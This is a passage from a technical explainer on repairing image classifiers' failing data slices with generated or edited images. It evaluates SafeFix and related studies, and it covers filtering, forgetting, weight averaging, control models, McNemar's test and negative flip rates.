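| ImageNet10: pink only | 13 | 9 |
| ImageNet10: fabric only | 13 | 10 |

Targeting several attributes removed more failing slices. But a slice counts as failing if its accuracy is just one point below the overall figure. On ImageNet10, a slice of 100 photographs with no real weakness would fall below that line about 40% of the time by chance. Some of the original 13 probably failed by chance, and retraining alone could remove them. The fall from 10 to 4 would be stronger evidence if Xu and colleagues had searched all slices again, since the later count would then include new failures. They don't specify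 whether they did this or only rechecked the original ten.

### A diagnosed and an undiagnosed slice

The most direct test of targeting used the CLIP network. Yellow and red hair were both rare in CelebA, but the network had low accuracy only on yellow hair. Generated images with yellow hair raised accuracy on the yellow-haired slice by 5.14 points, while those with red hair lowered accuracy on the red-haired slice by 0.81 points.

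Xu and colleagues conclude that a developer should generate images only for a confirmed weakness. The experiment supports this, but less strongly than it first appears. The loss of 0.81 points is about 5 of 621 portraits, which is well within the variation between training runs. The researchers chose the yellow-haired slice for its low score and measured its gain on the same validation set, so some of the 5-point gain may be regression to the mean. That probably doesn't explain all of it if the slice has several hundred portraits.

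The same test weakens the claim that SafeFix introduces no new errors, because accuracy fell on the slice for which the images were made. More importantly, Xu and colleagues compare only accuracies. The ResNet's 1.01-point gain on CelebA is a net gain of 202 correctly classified portraits, which could mean 202 corrected errors and no new ones, or 1,000 corrected and 798 new ones. To find out, they would need to compare the original and repaired models' answers on each portrait.

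### How much the edit and the filter contribute

Xu and colleagues also trained the ResNet on CelebA with each component removed. Without added images, its accuracy was 90.68%.

| Images | 1,000 added | 5,000 added | 10,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, unfiltered | 90.93% | 90.87% | 90.76% |
| Text only, filtered | 91.15% | 90.73% | 91.35% |
| Outlines and text, unfiltered | 91.35% | 91.32% | 91.54% |
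| Outlines and text, filtered | 91.69% | 91.38% | 91.71% |

Without filtering, images generated from real outlines gave accuracy 0.42 to 0.78 points higher than text-only images. Filtering the outline-based images added 0.06 to 0.34 points, and filtering 5,000 text-only images lowered accuracy slightly. The smallest of these differences amounts to 12 portraits, and Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs for this comparison, so the evidence for starting from real outlines is clearer than the evidence for filtering.

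Le, Lal and Howard (2023), in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, found even less benefit from strict checking. They generated pairs of images from captions that differ in one noun, such as a child with a remote control and a child with a toy. To keep the rest of the scene the same, they shared attention maps, which link each word to parts of the image, between the two images for some of the denoising steps. They made 100 versions of each pair, used CLIP to discard those that matched their captions poorly, and kept the remaining version whose visual change best matched the change in wording.

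Human annotators then picked the best-fitting caption for each of the 34,820 selected images. They chose the intended caption for 73%, the other caption for 13%, and both or neither for the rest. Yet Le and colleagues report that the images marked as incorrect did no harm when they trained CLIP on the collection.

These results don't contradict SafeFix's. Le and colleagues had already removed the worst images automatically, so the human check measured the value of a second filter. Their network also learned from whole captions, so even if the toy looks like a remote control, the words about the child and the room are still correct. A classifier has only one label per image, and if that label is wrong, the image is useless for training. Filtering therefore matters more for classification than for training on captions, and wrong labels are a bigger concern than slightly unnatural images.

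The filter can also introduce bias. Qwen2.5-VL accepted about 80% of the edits to a sad expression, while a second vision-language model, LLaVA-v1.5, accepted over 95%. Xu and colleagues preferred Qwen because it was stricter, but acceptance rates don't show which model is right. In a shadow repair, the filter might have the same weakness as the original model. If it doesn't recognise signs in deep shadow, it will discard the images the repair needs and keep the easy ones. A person should therefore check a sample of the rejected images as well as the accepted ones.

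### Why generated images tend to be too typical

Wiles and colleagues noticed that their classifier failed on 8% of real photographs of flies but on only 0.48% of generated ones. For crayfish, the figures were 18% and 0.93%. They suggest that the generator produces more "canonical and conservative" images than photographers do.

Yamaguchi and Fukuda studied this effect with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They added noise to real photographs for a certain number of steps, had a diffusion model remove it, and trained a classifier on the results. The more steps they used, the less of the original photograph remained.

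| Steps reconstructed, out of 100 | Accuracy on real test photographs |
|---|---|
| 0 (real photographs) | 89.52% |
| 30 | 88.84% |
| 50 | 87.41% |
| 70 | 85.76% |
| 100 (fully generated) | 84.15% |

A classifier trained on real photographs was also more certain about the generated images, which clustered near the middle of each category. Yamaguchi and Fukuda explain this mathematically. Each denoising step makes the image more probable given the training data, and the most probable images are typical. This seriously limits repairs, since a failing slice usually consists of atypical images. It is also a reason to prefer edits that keep much of a real photograph over images made from text alone.

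A newer generator doesn't solve the problem. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared 13 text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. For each model, they generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet categories and trained a ResNet-50 only on those images. The table shows some of the results.

| Source of training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on images from the same generator |
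|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| SDXL Turbo (2023) | 10.3% | 99.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline is uneven, but no later model matched Stable Diffusion 1.5, which both SafeFix and Chegini and Feizi's method use. Detection and segmentation followed the same trend in a smaller comparison. Adamkiewicz and colleagues identify two main reasons.

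One problem with generated images is a lack of variety. Given only a category name, newer models tend to produce a sharp, centred object on a plain or blurred background. Detailed captions written from real photographs improved the results considerably, so developers who use a recent generator should vary the prompts and describe the whole scene. SafeFix gets some variety from its edge maps, since each comes from a different photograph.

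The second reason is poor fine texture. The researchers trained one classifier on depth maps, which show only shape, and another limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The gap between training on real and generated images was much smaller for the depth maps than for the patches, and better captions hardly helped the patch classifier. Part of the damage comes from the compression inside the generator. When the researchers only compressed and decoded real photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5's network, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.5%. When the images contained only the finest details, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. Edited and relit photographs go through the same kind of compression, so they can lose texture even where the developer wanted no change.

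These experiments used generated images alone, whereas a repair adds a limited number to a real training set, so the low scores don't mean that such additions are harmful. They do show that a developer can't judge training images by their looks, or by how well a classifier does on more images from the same generator. Xu and colleagues treat a high score on held-out generated images as a sign of quality. In their comparison, a ResNet trained with SafeFix's images classified 82.63% of such images correctly, compared with 63.38% for one trained with HiBug's. In the table above, however, the two generators with the highest scores on their own images produced the worst training data.

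### Generated or retrieved photographs

A diffusion model learns what a shadowed sign looks like from real photographs. A developer who has access to those photographs may do better to search them for suitable examples and train on those. Burg, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *A Data Augmentation Perspective on Diffusion Models and Retrieval*, found that photographs retrieved from the generator's training data by a simple similarity search improved classifiers more than generated images did. Geng and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*. According to Adamkiewicz and colleagues, training on images from Stable Diffusion consistently gave worse results on real test photographs than training on images retrieved from its training data. Geng and colleagues also found that barely visible flaws in generated images can damage the details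 that distinguish similar categories.

Someone has to check the labels of retrieved images and, for a detector, draw the boxes. The condition may also be too rare in the collection or too hard to find with a text search. It is easy to search for "stop sign", but few captions mention that a branch shades the left half of the sign. Editing the developer's own photographs avoids the search and can keep the existing boxes.

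None of these comparisons is between retrieved and edited photographs of a confirmed failing slice. Xu and colleagues left HiBug2 out of their tests because it retrieves images from the web instead of generating them. They suggest applying SafeFix's filter to retrieved photographs in future work, which would let a developer compare the two sources under the same checks. Until someone makes that comparison, a developer who can find enough real photographs of the condition has good reason to try them first.

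## Training on the new images without losing old skills

Once the images pass the filter, the developer trains the model on them. This changes weights the model also uses for images it already gets right, so a repair can cause new errors. The developer has to choose which weights to train, how much the new images should count, and how to protect performance on other images.

### Which weights to train

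| Method | Weights that change | What it can repair | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from the start | All, from random values | Any weakness that the new images cover | Needs the original data and the full training time |
| Fine-tuning all weights | All, from their current values | Any weakness that the new images cover | Can harm performance elsewhere |
| Retraining the last layer | Only those of the last layer | Weaknesses where the earlier layers still supply the necessary information | Cannot recover lost information |

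Xu and colleagues retrained their classifiers from scratch. With 80,000 real portraits, 1,000 generated ones and 64 images per training step, 20 passes through the data take about 25,300 steps. This is practical for a small network but not for the largest ones. Training a large image-text model can take hundreds of thousands of hours on graphics processors, as Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*. They worked with CLIP, which had learned from 400 million images, so they started from its existing weights.

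Retraining only the last layer takes much less computation than retraining the whole model. In a classifier, the earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer computes a score for each category as a weighted sum of these features. Suppose two speed-limit signs in deep shadow, one for 30 and one for 80, produce exactly the same features. Any weighted sum is then the same for both signs, so no last layer can tell them apart. But if the features differ and the old last layer gave too much weight to other features, new weights can correct the error.

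Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a classifier that relies on a misleading cue has often still learned the features it needs. They trained a classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using composite images in which every waterbird stood in front of water and every landbird in front of land. Its accuracy was 38.4% on the worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same classifier scored 94% on the harder of the two bird types. Its earlier layers had learned to recognise the birds, even though its answers depended heavily on the background.

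They also found an exception in another set of images, where the top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and the bottom half showed a car or a truck. A new last layer could not reliably identify the vehicle from the features when the digit always matched the vehicle, but it could when the digit matched in only 99% of the images.

A developer can run the same check on shadowed signs by training a new last layer on real, labelled photographs, half of them shadowed, and testing the model on different ones. If accuracy on the shadowed signs stays low, the earlier layers probably don't supply the necessary information, and the developer has to train them too. The model should not have already trained on the photographs used for the new layer, because Kirichenko and colleagues got significantly better results that way.

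A good result doesn't prove that the model has stopped relying on the wrong cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group while leaving the model susceptible to misleading features.

### Freezing the early layers of a detector

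Researchers have given conflicting advice on whether to freeze layers (keep their weights fixed) when training detectors on synthetic images. *On Pre-Trained Image Features and Synthetic Images for Deep Learning* (2017) recommends freezing the layers that extract features and training only the rest. The feature-extracting layers have already learned from real photographs, and the paper argues that they turn even simple renderings into features close to those of real images.

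*Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018) found that freezing layers hurt more than it helped. *Analysis of Training Object Detection Models with Synthetic Data* (2022) compared several choices of which layers to train in a detector first trained on real photographs. Training all the layers worked best. Training only the detection heads, the final layers that output boxes and categories, gave an average precision at least 5 points below every other option.

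These comparisons measured how well the detectors learned the new task, not how much they forgot. Ruis, Liezenga and colleagues (2024) left the same gap in *Improving Object Detector Training on Synthetic Data*, although they set out to learn from synthetic images without forgetting features learned from real ones. They trained detectors on images from a video game and tested them on real drone photographs. A detector built on a transformer, the family of networks that includes the ViT, reached an mAP50 of 7.8% with little augmentation. Stronger augmentation, which blended, combined and rescaled the images, raised this to 16.2%. Detectors trained on real drone photographs reach 62% to 65%.

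On satellite images of aircraft, most of the same augmentations lowered accuracy. The categories were small, medium and large planes, so rescaling an image removed the size differences the detector had to learn. The results of Ruis and colleagues support strong, well-chosen augmentation for synthetic images, but they don't show that it prevents forgetting, because the team didn't retest the detectors on the kind of photographs used in their original training.

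### How much the new images count

The developer can give the synthetic images more or less influence with a weighted loss:

*L* = *L*<sub>real</sub> + λ × *L*<sub>synthetic</sub>

The effect of λ (lambda) depends on whether each part of the loss is a sum or an average over its images. The table shows the difference when 1,000 synthetic images are added to 80,000 real ones, assuming the typical loss per image is the same in both groups.

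| Weighting | Weight of one synthetic image, compared with one real image | Synthetic share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.2% |
| Sums, λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| Sums, λ = 10 | 10 | 11.1% |
| Averages, λ = 0.5 | 40 | 33.3% |
| Averages, λ = 1 | 80 | 50% |

Without weighting, a step with 64 randomly chosen images contains 0.8 synthetic images on average, and about 45% of steps contain none. Synthetic images can still influence training more than their 1.2% share of the data suggests, because images the model gets wrong have a higher loss. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on a typical real image and 0.2 on a typical synthetic one, the synthetic images contribute about 16% of the loss. This contribution shrinks as the model learns to classify them.

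A large weight also magnifies the mistakes the filter missed. If 20 of the 1,000 synthetic images have the wrong label and each counts 40 times, they do as much harm as 800 mislabelled real photographs.

Chegini and Feizi retrained the last layers of their classifiers with the weighted loss, using 30 real photographs for each ImageNet category. As they raised λ, accuracy rose on the held-out errors and fell on the general test photographs. They chose a λ of 0.5, where both accuracies levelled off. At this setting, overall accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 networks and fell by 0.02 points in the other.

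These figures may be slightly too favourable, because Chegini and Feizi chose λ using the same two sets of photographs on which they report the results. A developer should choose λ on validation images and keep the test images for the final evaluation.

Adding more synthetic images also increases their share, but it makes the training set less like the images the model will process in use. When Xu and colleagues added 10,000 generated portraits, the share with red hair rose from 3% to 14% in the training set but stayed at 3% in the validation set. They suggest that too many similar synthetic patterns may be one reason the larger additions brought little further gain. The mix of labels also matters, because if most of the added shadows fall on stop signs, the model can learn to treat a shadow as evidence of a stop sign.

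### A fixed set or a new shadow each time

With a fixed set of 1,000 shadowed photographs, the model trains on the same 1,000 shadows in every pass, so it may learn to recognise those particular pictures instead of shadowed signs in general. ShadowCast instead adds a new shadow with probability *p* each time the program loads a photograph. With *p* = 0.5, 80,000 photographs and 20 passes, the model trains on about 800,000 different shadowed images and as many unaltered ones.

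This is practical only if the edit is fast. At ShadowCast's speed of 17 milliseconds per image, 800,000 shadows take less than four hours of processor time. SafeFix's generator makes about 1,000 images an hour, so it would need more than a month. Nobody can inspect 800,000 images, so the program has to limit how dark each shadow is and where it falls. Setting *p* = 0.5 is also a much stronger intervention than adding a fixed set of 1,000 images. Matching that set's 1.2% share would require a *p* of about 0.012.

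If *p* is 1, the network is never trained on normal photographs, so the loss doesn't penalize errors on them. For example, a very simple detector might multiply the contrast of an edge by a single weight, *w*, and report a sign if the result exceeds 10. In full light, the edge of a sign has a contrast of 30 and a crack in a wall has a contrast of 12. With *w* = 0.5, the results are 15 and 6, so the detector correctly reports the sign and not the crack.

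Now suppose the program halves the brightness of every training image, which reduces the contrasts to 15 and 6. A weight of about 0.95 best separates them, giving the sign a score of 14.3 and the crack 5.7. But in a normal photograph the crack now scores 11.4, so the detector reports it as a sign. A program that shades only part of each photograph does less harm, because the rest keeps its normal brightness. Leaving a good share of the photographs unaltered is still safer.

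### Why fine-tuning can cause forgetting

Forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting, is a loss of performance on old tasks when a network learns a new one. It happens because the network uses the same weights for all kinds of images.

For example, the simple detector misses a sign in shadow when *w* = 0.5, because the sign's contrast of 18 gives it a score of only 9. If the developer fine-tunes on shadowed signs alone, every increase in *w* lowers the loss. Suppose training stops at *w* = 0.9. The shadowed sign now scores 16.2, and the detector finds it. But the crack in full light scores 10.8, so the detector now mistakes it for a sign. The loss did not measure this new error because the fine-tuning images contained no cracks.

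Ilharco and colleagues measured this effect when they fine-tuned a small version of CLIP on nine tasks, one after another. They combined its average accuracy on the nine tasks with its accuracy on ImageNet, weighting the two equally. The combined accuracy was 4.6 points lower after fine-tuning than before.

### Keeping the old data in the training set

If the fine-tuning data also include cracks in full light, the loss rises when the detector mistakes them for signs. Any *w* between 0.56 and 0.83 classifies the lit sign, the shadowed sign and the crack correctly, and training on the mixed data moves *w* toward that range. A real network may have no such solution that training can reach, and keeping the old data does not always prevent it from losing old skills. But when Dreossi and colleagues added counterexamples to the original images, performance on ordinary test images hardly changed.

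Training in stages is another way to use both kinds of data. *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* (2019), a survey, describes an object detection experiment in which training on synthetic images and then fine-tuning on a small number of real ones worked better than mixing the same real images in from the start. But that experiment aimed to train a good detector, not to repair an existing one. If the final stage of a repair uses real photographs with few shadowed signs, it could undo part of the gain.

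### Smaller steps, frozen layers and penalties

A developer may not have the original data, or may find that mixing it with the new images is not enough. Several other methods limit how much fine-tuning can change the model. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) compared these methods on CLIP. They fine-tuned the model on ImageNet photographs, then tested it on five other collections with the same kinds of objects, including sketches, sculptures and photographs that classifiers often get wrong.

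| Version of CLIP | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on the five other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Last layer fine-tuned, then averaged with the original | 83.7% | 75.9% |
| All weights fine-tuned, then averaged with the original | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning all the weights lowered scores on the other collections by 4.8 points. Freezing everything except the last layer reduced this loss to 0.8 points, and accuracy on ImageNet was only 1 point lower. Freezing is therefore a good choice when the features already contain the necessary information.

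Smaller training steps, set by a lower learning rate, also reduce forgetting. When Wortsman and colleagues raised the learning rate for a smaller CLIP model from 0.0000001 to 0.00003, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 5 points, but accuracy on the other collections fell by 8. Learning rates of 0.000003 and 0.00003 gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, yet accuracy on the other collections differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who chooses the learning rate by accuracy on shadowed signs alone could therefore lose accuracy on other images without noticing.

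Adding a penalty to the loss that grows with the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones can keep the weights close to their old values. This penalty treats every weight alike, although some matter much more than others for the old images. A variant called elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the important weights more heavily.

The developer can also penalise changes in the model's outputs rather than its weights. The program runs the original model and the new one on ordinary photographs and adds the difference between their outputs to the loss. If the original gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 and the new model gives it 0.6, the penalty pushes the new model back toward 0.9. The photographs don't need labels, but the developer should exclude the kind of images the original model fails on, because the penalty would preserve its errors on them.

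*Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) instead inserts small trainable layers, called adapters, into the network. Each adapter adds a correction to the features that pass through it, so an adapter with all-zero weights leaves the model unchanged. During training, the program keeps a running average of the adapters' weights and uses this average in the finished model.

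### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy, WiSE-FT, which fine-tunes the model as usual and then averages each weight with its original value:

θ = (1 − α) × θ<sub>original</sub> + α × θ<sub>fine-tuned</sub>

Here θ (theta) stands for the weights and α for a number between 0 and 1. In the simple detector, the original weight is 0.5 and the fine-tuned weight is 0.9, so α = 0.5 gives an average of 0.7. The shadowed sign then scores 12.6 and the crack 8.4, so the detector gets both right.

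Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights works in a real network because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and seems to stay in a region where the models in between are also accurate. Averaging two networks trained from different random weights usually gives a model that performs no better than guessing, so a developer who retrains from scratch can't use this remedy.

With α = 0.5, the averaged CLIP in the table did better than both the original and the fine-tuned model, on ImageNet and on the other collections. Wortsman and colleagues studied why in the version where only the last layer had changed. In that version, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' scores. The original tended to be more confident on the other collections and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so the average tended to match the prediction of whichever model was better suited to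 the image.

When fine-tuning has changed all the weights, the developer can average the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models instead of their weights. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (2024) calls this an output-space ensemble. It requires running both models on every image, while averaging the weights produces a single model that takes no extra computation to run.

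Early stopping, a lower learning rate and a penalty for changing the weights offer a similar compromise between old and new performance. Ilharco and colleagues found that averaging could match the results of all three by varying α. The developer can try many values of α without further training, whereas each new learning rate or penalty requires another training run.

Ilharco and colleagues applied their version of the method, called patching, to a known weakness of CLIP. If a photograph of a cat includes a note with the word "dog", CLIP may label the cat a dog. They made synthetic training images by writing wrong category names on existing photographs, fine-tuned CLIP on them, and averaged the original and fine-tuned weights. They tested the resulting model on 110 real photographs of objects with notes attached. Accuracy rose by 41 percentage points, or about 45 photographs, even though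 the synthetic images did not include the categories of these objects. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than 1 percentage point.

This experiment is close to a shadow repair because it starts from a known weakness, uses a simple edit that leaves the label valid, and tests the result on real photographs. It doesn't show how well the same synthetic images would have worked with another remedy, such as mixing in the original data.

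Averaging also helped with repeated repairs. When Ilharco and colleagues averaged the small CLIP model's weights after each of the nine tasks, its combined accuracy rose by 11 points instead of falling by 4.6. Training on all nine tasks together and averaging once worked even better, which suggests that repairing several weaknesses together, when possible, is better than repairing them one at a time. Averaging was more effective for larger models, and less effective for ResNets than for vision transformers of similar size.

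Ilharco and colleagues usually picked the α that gave the highest equally weighted average of old and new accuracy, but this average can rise while overall accuracy falls if the slice is rare. Suppose that shadowed signs make up 5% of the images the model receives in use, and that some α raises accuracy on them by 10 points but lowers it by 2 points on the rest. The equal average rises by 4 points, but accuracy over all images falls by 1.4. The developer should decide in advance how large a loss on ordinary images is acceptable, then choose the α that helps the slice most within that limit.

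These results on averaging are from 2021 and 2022 and concern image classifiers, mostly versions of CLIP. Wortsman and colleagues left object detection to future work. SafeFix (2025) provides no evidence about averaging because it retrains its classifiers from the start.

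## Testing whether the repair worked

A higher score on shadowed signs can come from the generated images, longer training, or an easy test. To tell these causes apart, the developer needs suitable test images, control models, and a count of the images on which the original and repaired models differ.

### Four sets of test images

| Test images | What they measure |
|---|---|
| Real photographs of the weakness | Whether the repair works in use |
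| Synthetic images of the weakness, made by a different method | Whether the model copes with shadows in general or only with the kind in its training images |
| Real photographs without the weakness | New errors on ordinary images |
| Images with other difficulties, such as rain, night or blur | Whether the repair created a weakness elsewhere |

The real photographs of the weakness matter most, and the developer should set them aside before the work begins. Photographs that helped to reveal the weakness give too favourable a result because of regression to the mean. Photographs used to tune the generator do too, because if someone tries ten attenuation factors and keeps the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. The developer therefore needs one set of photographs for finding the weakness, another for tuning, and a third for a single final test. Dividing them by place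 or journey is safest, since otherwise frames of the same sign can end up in more than one set.

A test set that contains only the original model's errors can also make a slight general improvement look like a large repair. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Among classifiers more accurate than that ResNet-50, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet was associated with at least 8 additional points on ImageNet-A.

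For the synthetic test, a developer who trained on darkened polygons could use shadows from rendered masks or a simulator. A model that improves only on polygons has probably learned to handle their sharp edges. Wiles and colleagues made a similar check, using a second image generator, DALL·E 2, to test weaknesses they had found with another. Their classifier mistook none of 30 flies for bees, but it mistook 9 of 30 flies on flowers. They then tried photographs from an image search, again 30 for each description. The classifier mistook no flies for bees, but it mistook two of the flies on flowers. It mistook no crayfish for a chain-link fence, but it mistook four of the crayfish in nets. The photographs show the same pattern, but differences this small could be due to chance.

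Synthetic test images also need filtering, and a poor filter makes the test too easy. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) compared two filters on generated images that people had labelled by hand. A filter based only on CLIP wrongly discarded 36% of the valid images, compared with 12% for their own filter. The CLIP filter discarded more of the hard images, so the measured drop in the classifier's accuracy was too small.

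For a detector, the ordinary photographs should include dark patches with no sign in them. Without these, the test can miss a fall in precision.

### Control models

A control model differs from the repaired model in only one part of its training. Both start from the same original weights and train for the same number of steps at the same learning rate.

| Control model trained on | What the comparison shows |
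|---|---|
| The old data only | Whether longer training explains the gain |
| The same number of untargeted synthetic images | Whether any additional images would have helped as much |
| Photographs with random changes in overall brightness | Whether the model needed practice with darkness in general, not with shadows |
| The same number of real photographs of the weakness | How far the generated images fall short of real ones |

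Longer training alone can raise accuracy substantially. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) reports a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with synthetic noise, blur and weather. Accuracy rose from 64.5% after 145 passes through the training data to 70.7% at the end of the planned training, with no other change. If someone had added shadowed images after pass 145, they might have credited the images with the whole gain.

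The control with untargeted images is needed to test whether diagnosing the weakness was worth the effort. For TaxiNet, this kind of comparison showed that varied general scenes helped more than scenes chosen for the model's failures.

Generic augmentation needs careful tuning before it can serve as a fair control. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) tested several generic methods on matching points between photographs of similar objects. On photographs with natural distortions, the baseline scored 62.75, while three widely used methods scored 62.01 (RandAug), 61.02 (AugMix) and 57.53 (AutoAug). If AutoAug were the only control, a repair with no effect would seem to gain more than five points, so the developer should always report the original model's score too.

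Without a matching control, it is hard to tell how much of a gain came from the generated images and how much from extra training. Liu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-aware Unified Model for Instance Segmentation*, added trainable layers to SAM 3, a general-purpose segmentation model. They trained these layers and the part of the model that draws the outlines on photographs paired with re-lit copies, some with added shadows. On one collection, mIoU rose by 0.060 on the unaltered photographs and by 0.059 on the re-lit ones. The similar gains suggest that most of the improvement came from further training on the task and little from the re-lighting. A control with the same layers, trained only on unaltered photographs, would measure the effect of that further training. The unmodified SAM 3 also scored almost the same on the unaltered photographs (0.7607) as on the re-lit ones (0.7602),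 so on average the re-lit copies exposed hardly any weakness to repair.

Suppose the models score as follows on shadowed signs.

| Model | Accuracy on shadowed signs |
|---|---|
| Original | 70% |
| Control: old data only | 71% |
| Control: untargeted synthetic images | 72% |
| Control: random brightness changes | 74% |
| Repaired | 77% |
| Control: real photographs of the weakness | 82% |

The repaired model gained 7 points, but training with random brightness changes, which take almost no work, gained 4. Training on the same number of real photographs gained 12, so the generated images achieved a little over half the improvement of real ones. If real photographs are scarce, the developer can still train a comparison model on the few available, provided they are not the test photographs.

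### Comparing two models image by image

Since both models see the same test images, the developer can compare their answers on each one. Suppose the test has 200 shadowed photographs.

| | Repaired model right | Repaired model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 130 | 10 |
| Original model wrong | 24 | 36 |

The repair fixed 24 images and broke 10. The number of correct answers rose from 140 to 154, a gain of 7 points.

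McNemar's exact test shows whether chance could easily explain such a gain. It uses only the 34 images on which one model was right and the other wrong, because the other 166 don't favor either model. If the two models were equally good, each of the 34 would be as likely to be a fixed image as a broken one, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of 10 or fewer broken images is then

*P* = [C(34, 0) + C(34, 1) + … + C(34, 10)] / 2<sup>34</sup> = 208,791,332 / 17,179,869,184 ≈ 0.012

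where C(34, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 34. An equally lopsided result in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles this figure to give a p-value of 0.024. A difference this large would appear in about one in 40 comparisons of equally good models.

Pairing makes the comparison more sensitive. With pairing, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the gain is 1.4 to 12.6 points. If the developer treated the two accuracies as results from separate sets of 200 images, the interval would be −1.6 to 15.6 points, which includes zero.

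The number of images still matters. On 100 photographs, a repair that fixes 12 errors and introduces 5 again gains 7 points, but the p-value is 0.14. Xu and colleagues tested SafeFix on several slices about this small.

Here too, repeated frames of the same sign should count as one case. For a detector, the developer can count fixed and broken objects instead of images. McNemar's test compares right and wrong results, so it doesn't apply to a score such as IoU. For these scores, the developer can draw many random samples of the test images, with repeats allowed, and see how much the difference between the models' scores varies.

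A low p-value applies only to the two networks tested. If the developer repeats the same repair from another random start, the result may be better or worse. To judge the method rather than one network, the developer should train each model several times and report the spread of the results.

### Counting new errors

The same comparison on ordinary photographs can reveal damage that average accuracy doesn't show. Suppose the original model labels 950 of 1,000 well-lit signs correctly. If the repaired model corrects 25 of the original's errors but mislabels 30 signs that the original labeled correctly, accuracy falls only from 95.0% to 94.5%.

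McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.59 here, but this doesn't prove that the repair is harmless. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 1.0. If the developer had decided in advance to accept a loss of at most 1 point, this test couldn't show that the repair meets the limit. Showing that would take about 8,500 photographs, assuming the same proportions of fixed and broken images.

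Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced a measure for such damage in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They call each new error a negative flip, and the share of test images with one the negative flip rate, which is 3% in this example. They point out that software built around the old model may depend on its correct answers, so an update can cause trouble even if it raises average accuracy.

Retraining a network always introduces some new errors. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If each network was right on half of those, replacing one with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of all images without changing overall accuracy. Fine-tuning from the old weights reduces these new errors but doesn't eliminate them. When the researchers fine-tuned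 a classifier after doubling its training data, it corrected errors on about 69 of every 1,000 test images and introduced errors on 33.

The 30 new errors therefore need a comparison too. If the control trained only on the old data makes 28 new errors on ordinary images, the added shadows probably did not cause most of the 30. Users will still encounter these errors, so the developer should look at what they are, because 20 missed stop signs and 10 other mistakes are more worrying than 30 unrelated ones.

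An accurate model makes few errors, so its negative flip rate will usually be low. Yan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the rate by the value expected if the two models made their errors independently. In the example, the repaired model is wrong on 5.5% of all images, so independent errors would affect about 52 of the 950 that the original got right. The 30 new errors are 57% of that number. For two separately trained ResNet-18 classifiers on ImageNet, the figure was 30%, even though their raw rate of 6.4% was about twice the 3% here. By this measure, the repair breaks a lot of images.

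Yan and colleagues also proposed a remedy called focal distillation. It uses the output penalty from the previous section but gives six times as much weight to training images that the old model got right. For the two ResNet-18 classifiers, this reduced new errors from 6.44% to 2.35% of the images, while the overall error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues later studied updates that add new categories (*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, 2025). They define the margin as the score of the correct category minus the highest score of any other, and argue that adding categories shrinks the margins, so slight changes can turn right answers into wrong ones. Their method gives the new categories a bonus during training and removes it afterwards, which forces the network to learn wider margins for the old categories. It also uses focal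 distillation from both the old model and a separately trained new one.

With a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, one version of the method reduced the negative flip rate from 9.15% to 6.09% while barely changing the overall error rate. Another reached 6.02%, but its overall error rate was 1.2 points higher than without the method. A shadow repair normally adds no categories, so these figures can't be used to predict its new errors. The margin is still useful for deciding which ordinary photographs to check, though Ricci and colleagues warn that images the old model classified with high confidence can flip too.

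### Average shadows and the worst shadow

The result also depends on which shadow the tester adds to each photograph. Average accuracy is the share of correct answers over many random shadows. Worst-case accuracy is the share of photographs the model gets right under every shadow tried in a search.

Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy can be very different. Suppose a tester adds 100 random shadows to each of 1,000 signs, and the model gets 95% of the 100,000 images right. If the model misreads each sign under five of its shadows, worst-case accuracy is 0%, because no sign is read correctly under all of them. If all the errors come from 50 signs that the model misreads under every shadow, worst-case accuracy is 95%.

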